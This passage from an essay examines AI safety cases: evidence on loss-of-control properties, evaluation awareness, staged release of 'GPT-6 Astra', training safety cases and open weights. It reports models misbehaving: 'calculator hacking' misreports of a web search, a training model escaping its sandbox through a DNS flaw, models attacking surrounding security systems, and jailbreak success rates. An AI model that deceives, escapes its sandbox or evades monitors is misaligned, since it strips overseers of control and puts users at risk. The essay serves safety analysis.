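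Research on more serious dangers has the same weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and would generalise beyond the experiment. They rated each of these as reasonable, calling for caution, or insufficient. Some studies examined several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

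| Property | Assessments | Evidence for / against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that fitted the training) | 1 | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | 2 | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
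| Self-preservation | 2 | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. For external validity, 24 assessments received "caution", one received "insufficient" and none received "reasonable". This is as much a problem for a developer citing a reassuring study as for a critic citing an alarming one.

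The review's judgement on situational awareness seems to conflict with OpenAI's measurements, but the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and situational awareness includes a model's knowledge of itself as well as its ability to tell tests from use. Uuk and colleagues describe this judgement as the most sensitive to scoring. More generous scoring would change it to "weakly plausible", and stricter scoring to "highly implausible". The judgement is therefore a poor reason to assume that current models cannot recognise tests.

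### Tests built from real use

The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use comes from the OpenAI study that found standard tests easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next response. They measured how often the responses contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these rates with those after the newer model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

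The predictions were good overall. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For types of forbidden content, it was right in 92% of such cases, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts, which is little better than chance.

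The method also made it much less of a problem that models can recognize when they are being tested. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The method removes most of the clues that distinguish standard tests from real use, though these results don't prove that GPT-5.2 took the simulated conversations for real.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight.

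The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. This comes close to a direct test of the same-policy assumption, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same and only the surrounding software differs. Most of the largest errors remained. Without those errors, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An ordinary difference between the test software and the real product had made the prediction wrong, which can happen even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

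Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the model the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. A second model then tried to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated sessions. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the first model had none of these aids.

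The coding agent's developer could run such a simulation for its own staff, but it would not have the code or past sessions of customers it has never met. The ChatGPT predictions have a similar gap, because they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The predictions therefore did not cover uses like the office manager's shared drive.

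Public data can partly substitute for recent private data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is quite good for old conversations from different users, but they were still ordinary chats. The method is also likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

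### What would settle the question for one property

The evidence needed depends on the property. h ⊃ Safe does not require the same-policy assumption, because the operating system's block works whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

A developer can test a claim about frequency by publishing a prediction before release and checking it afterwards with the same monitor. The developer might predict that the agent will delete outside files in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and say in advance how large an error would count as failure. A correct prediction would support the claim for that version of the agent and that group of customers. It would not cover a new group with different tools, and the check comes too late to protect the first customers unless the release starts small.

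To find out whether recognising tests affects deletions, the developer needs an experiment that nobody has yet reported for a property like this one. Testers would give the agent the same tasks but randomly assign each run to a condition designed to make it think either that the work is real or that it is being tested. They would need separate evidence that the conditions changed whether the agent thought it was being tested, and they would count deletions, not the agent's statements about tests. As with red-teaming, they should also try the method on an agent known to have the fault, in this case one trained to delete files only when it thinks the work is real.

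If the coding agent deleted nothing in 3,000 independent runs under each condition, the 3/n formula would put both deletion rates below 0.1%. Recognising a test could then change the deletion rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points on those tasks.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be unattainable in tests for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices, since the most realistic test of whether a model would escape its developer's control is to give it a real chance to do so.

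## Whether the assumptions can be kept true after release

The claim h ⊃ Safe does not depend on how the coding agent's model behaves in real use, but it shows that a customer is safe only while h is true, meaning that her operating system blocks outside writes. The developer can't inspect every customer's system, but it can ship the block as part of the product, require customers to show that the block is on, or watch for failures and withdraw the claim when one occurs. Each method replaces h with another assumption, which may or may not be easier to defend.

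### Building the condition into the product

Suppose the developer starts shipping the agent only inside a container that blocks outside writes. If the block always comes with the container, the developer can replace h with the condition that the agent runs in this container with its original settings. The customer can meet this condition without understanding write permissions, by installing the product and leaving its settings unchanged, as most people do anyway.

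The developer now assumes that the container works and that the customer leaves it alone. Containers have bugs, and a customer who finds the block annoying may change the settings. Still, these are much better assumptions than h, because the developer can test the container on every operating system it supports, and one repair protects everybody who installs the update.

The block will also hinder some legitimate work. If the agent cannot update a settings file outside the workspace, an impatient customer may run the agent without the container. The developer could offer a narrow exception, such as a gate that allows one approved write at a time, so that customers have less reason to remove the whole block.

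### Requiring the condition and checking it

The developer cannot build some conditions into the product. For example, an agent may be able to get into an online storage account if the customer has left a password in the workspace. The developer can tell customers not to leave passwords there, but the instruction is not evidence that they follow it. Having them tick a box to confirm that they have followed it is only slightly better evidence, since they may tick it just to get to the next screen.

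A program can check some of these assumptions. Before the agent starts, a launcher could try to create a harmless file outside the workspace and refuse to continue if it succeeds. It could also search the workspace for passwords. The developer then assumes that the check passes only where the condition holds. But the launcher might test one folder when the agent can write to a different one, or miss a password in an unusual format. A check at launch also shows little about conditions later in the day, when the customer may have given the agent administrator rights to finish a job.

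Whether a condition stays true also depends on the customer's motives. The office manager has no reason to fool the launcher because she wants to keep her files, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has a reason to get around its safeguards. Conditions that depend on the user's cooperation can therefore be reasonable protection against accidents, but they are nearly useless against deliberate misuse unless the developer can check them without relying on the user, for instance by verifying who holds an account.

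### Watching for failure and withdrawing the claim

The developer could instead have the agent report every deletion outside the workspace, and suspend the agent when a report arrives. This relies on the report arriving before the harm is done. If the agent deletes 100 files a second, a customer loses 3,500 files if the report takes 35 seconds to arrive and 180,000 if it takes half an hour.

Those delays are realistic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI set up for its strongest models when they use tools in training and evaluation. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The Chinese technology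 site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that by November 2026 OpenAI also had a control that stops further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction, so the control does not help people notice a problem sooner.

The best argument for releasing a system in stages is that an alarm that comes too late for one customer may still protect the others. The coding agent's 2,000 clean runs did not rule out 1,500 deletions a day across a million tasks. At that rate, if the developer needed a day to notice and suspend the agent, about 1,500 deletions would be expected in that time. If the developer had first released the agent to a group running 1,000 tasks a day, the expected number would be one or two.

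OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company using this approach with a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This was possible because the model had few users and OpenAI could switch it off.

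Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a later proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability level. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. A developer therefore cannot assume an alarm that worked for one model will work for its successor.

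### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is too capable at cyberattacks for an inability argument, so OpenAI's case for releasing it depends on conditions that OpenAI has to maintain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the plan. A small group of testers gets access for advanced cybersecurity work first. Access then widens through Daybreak Blue, a programme meant to support defensive work. The plan uses all three methods:

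| Method | OpenAI's measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build it in | Train Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. | A user finds wording that gets past the training. |
| Require and check | Limit advanced functions to selected users, and apply stricter refusals to accounts judged to be higher risk. | A selected user misuses the access, or somebody steals the account. |
| Watch and withdraw | Use classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. | The classifiers miss the activity or act too late. |

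OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who gets past the model still has to get past the classifiers. Still, with this refusal rate, OpenAI could not rest its case on refusals alone.

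The evidence about Astra acting on its own initiative is similarly mixed. OpenAI built traps to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI says its own figures describe the test conditions, which had no cyber safeguards, rather than normal use.

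OpenAI concludes that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An agent could delete every file in the office manager's company without coming near that level. The claim therefore covers only extreme outcomes under the conditions in the table, and a customer would be wrong to read it as a general assurance.

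A staged release has another weakness. The people OpenAI chooses to test advanced cyber functions are probably more skilled and careful than later users, so good results among them are weak evidence about an office that links its projects to a shared archive. In the logic, a claim still holds when a condition is added but may fail when one is removed, and each wider stage removes a condition on who the users are. OpenAI also plans to recalibrate its safeguards so that they interrupt legitimate work less, which may relax another condition. The safety argument for one stage therefore needs new evidence before it can be applied to the next.

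Commercial pressure can affect a condition, and the monitor is an example. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be asked to review the action before continuing. For companies that use Astra through the API, the task stops instead. Stopping is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully, but it interrupts more legitimate work and gives customers a reason to complain.

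By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to outside users. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that the model's alignment and system-level controls become more important as access widens. This partly means relying more on the model's own behaviour as its surroundings become less familiar, which is where test results are weakest. OpenAI answers that several layers protect people even if one fails. That is a good answer if the layers fail separately, but a customer who gives the coding agent administrator rights may disable the block, the launcher's check and the log at once.

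### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

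The guidelines cover only this kind of training and not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They therefore do not address unknown users and tools. They are still informative, because a training run takes place on the developer's own computers, where assumptions should be easiest to keep true. Several of the guidelines protect an assumption that a safety case for training would need:

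- The model behaves well for reasons other than recognising a test. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- The model's written reasoning helps people to monitor it. Automated graders should not see the reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitors.
- The sandbox holds. Developers should attack it using versions of the model from the training run itself, after a safety analysis, and close any gaps they find.
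- The records are accurate. Developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can later alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This rule is sensible because an inattentive employee then causes a delay instead of an accident. The veto is weaker protection because it relies on managers to stop a project that their own company wants to finish. OpenAI tries to encourage this by making the managers who run the training answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

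The guidelines also ask developers to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use to generate training data or grade other models. Withdrawing a claim about the coding agent would require similar tracing of where the agent is used. If another company has built a product on the agent, the developer also has to reach that company's customers, and may not know who they are.

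Such assumptions are hard to keep true even in a developer's own systems. On 20 September, shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system.

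### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights, one of the forms of deployment that Buhl and colleagues mention, is the hardest for a safety case. Anyone can copy the weights and run them on their own computer. The developer can supply a container, but users don't have to use it. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot see whether people comply. It cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger.

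This affects some claims far more than others. If the coding agent used an open-weight model, h ⊃ Safe would still hold, because the block doesn't depend on which model is behind it. A customer who wants to keep her files can still turn the block on. But the claim that the model will not help anyone with a cyberattack depends on conditions that attackers want to remove. They can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. A claim about misuse must therefore hold without any safeguards, even after a skilled attacker has modified the model.

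OpenAI tried to support a claim of this sort when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. For the study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous it could become if someone else did the same. The modified versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level of capability in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

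This is the right kind of test for open weights, because it doesn't assume that safeguards stay in place. It is still an inability argument, however, and assumes that the researchers' modifications were about as effective as any that outsiders would find. That assumption is more credible for OpenAI, which knew the model well and had plenty of computing power, than it would be for a small testing firm. But outsiders have unlimited time, and they can combine the weights with tools that did not exist in 2025. A developer can respond to such progress with a new safety case, but once it has published the weights, it cannot enforce new restrictions as it could if it alone hosted the model.

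The comparison with other open-weight models supports a narrower claim, that one more release may add little danger if equally capable weights are already public. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if each developer uses the last release as the baseline, a series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because o3's level of capability is fixed.

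### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to a developer's description of use. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the specific context and conditions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both, so they cannot escape responsibility for an obvious misuse by writing a condition against it. If the coding agent were a high-risk system, its developer would probably have to consider customers who give it administrator rights.

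An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, because that category mostly depends on particular uses, such as selecting job applicants. But if a company changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. This puts the duties on the party that knows the setting, though that party may know little about the model. Railway practice similarly requires a specific safety case from whoever installs a generic part.

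The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable ones. A company that signs up to the chapter must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. This is close to asking for Ψ, but it covers only conditions that the company can foresee, so a developer that had never thought about linked folders would not list them.

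Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A company that hosts its model can see some of these integrations, but a company that releases open weights would have to learn about them from the news.

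A developer might hope to avoid listing conditions by assigning a probability to every possible input and calculating the overall risk. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that this would not give it a justified model of deployment. A little notation shows why. Let xₜ be the input at step t, from a user or a tool, and yₜ the model's response. The probability of a whole interaction is the product, over all steps, of

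Q(xₜ | everything before) × M(yₜ | everything before, and xₜ).

M describes the model, and the developer can sample from it as often as it likes. Q describes what users and tools send. The developer can easily write down a Q that covers every possible input, for example by making longer inputs less probable. The calculation then gives an exact failure rate for that Q, which may not match what any real population of users and tools sends.

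The agent with the linked-folder fault, for example, fails on 0.001% of tasks if Q makes such folders as rare as they were in the tests, and on 50% if Q matches the office's work. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either Q. Mukundan and colleagues add that past conversations alone cannot identify the process behind future inputs, because those inputs may depend on the model's responses, the interface and the way people work. If a new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes, for instance, customers may trust it with their shared drives, in which case the developer would have changed Q by improving M.

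Good predictions are still possible. Williams and colleagues predicted rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT quite well from earlier conversations, because they had reason to expect that ordinary users would keep behaving similarly. Mukundan and colleagues accept that there may be a defensible probability model for a bounded workflow. Where there is none, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

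Mukundan and colleagues also propose a document called a Validity Case, for systems whose outputs affect people's rights or opportunities. It would specify which changes require new validation, such as a new model, a new group of patients or a new workflow, and name who can suspend use. If an important assumption fails, the institution would have to suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends, and reconsider past decisions. They want limits on use to appear in interfaces and staff procedures, because a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect. For the coding agent, this favours a launcher that refuses to start rather than a warning in the manual. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions.
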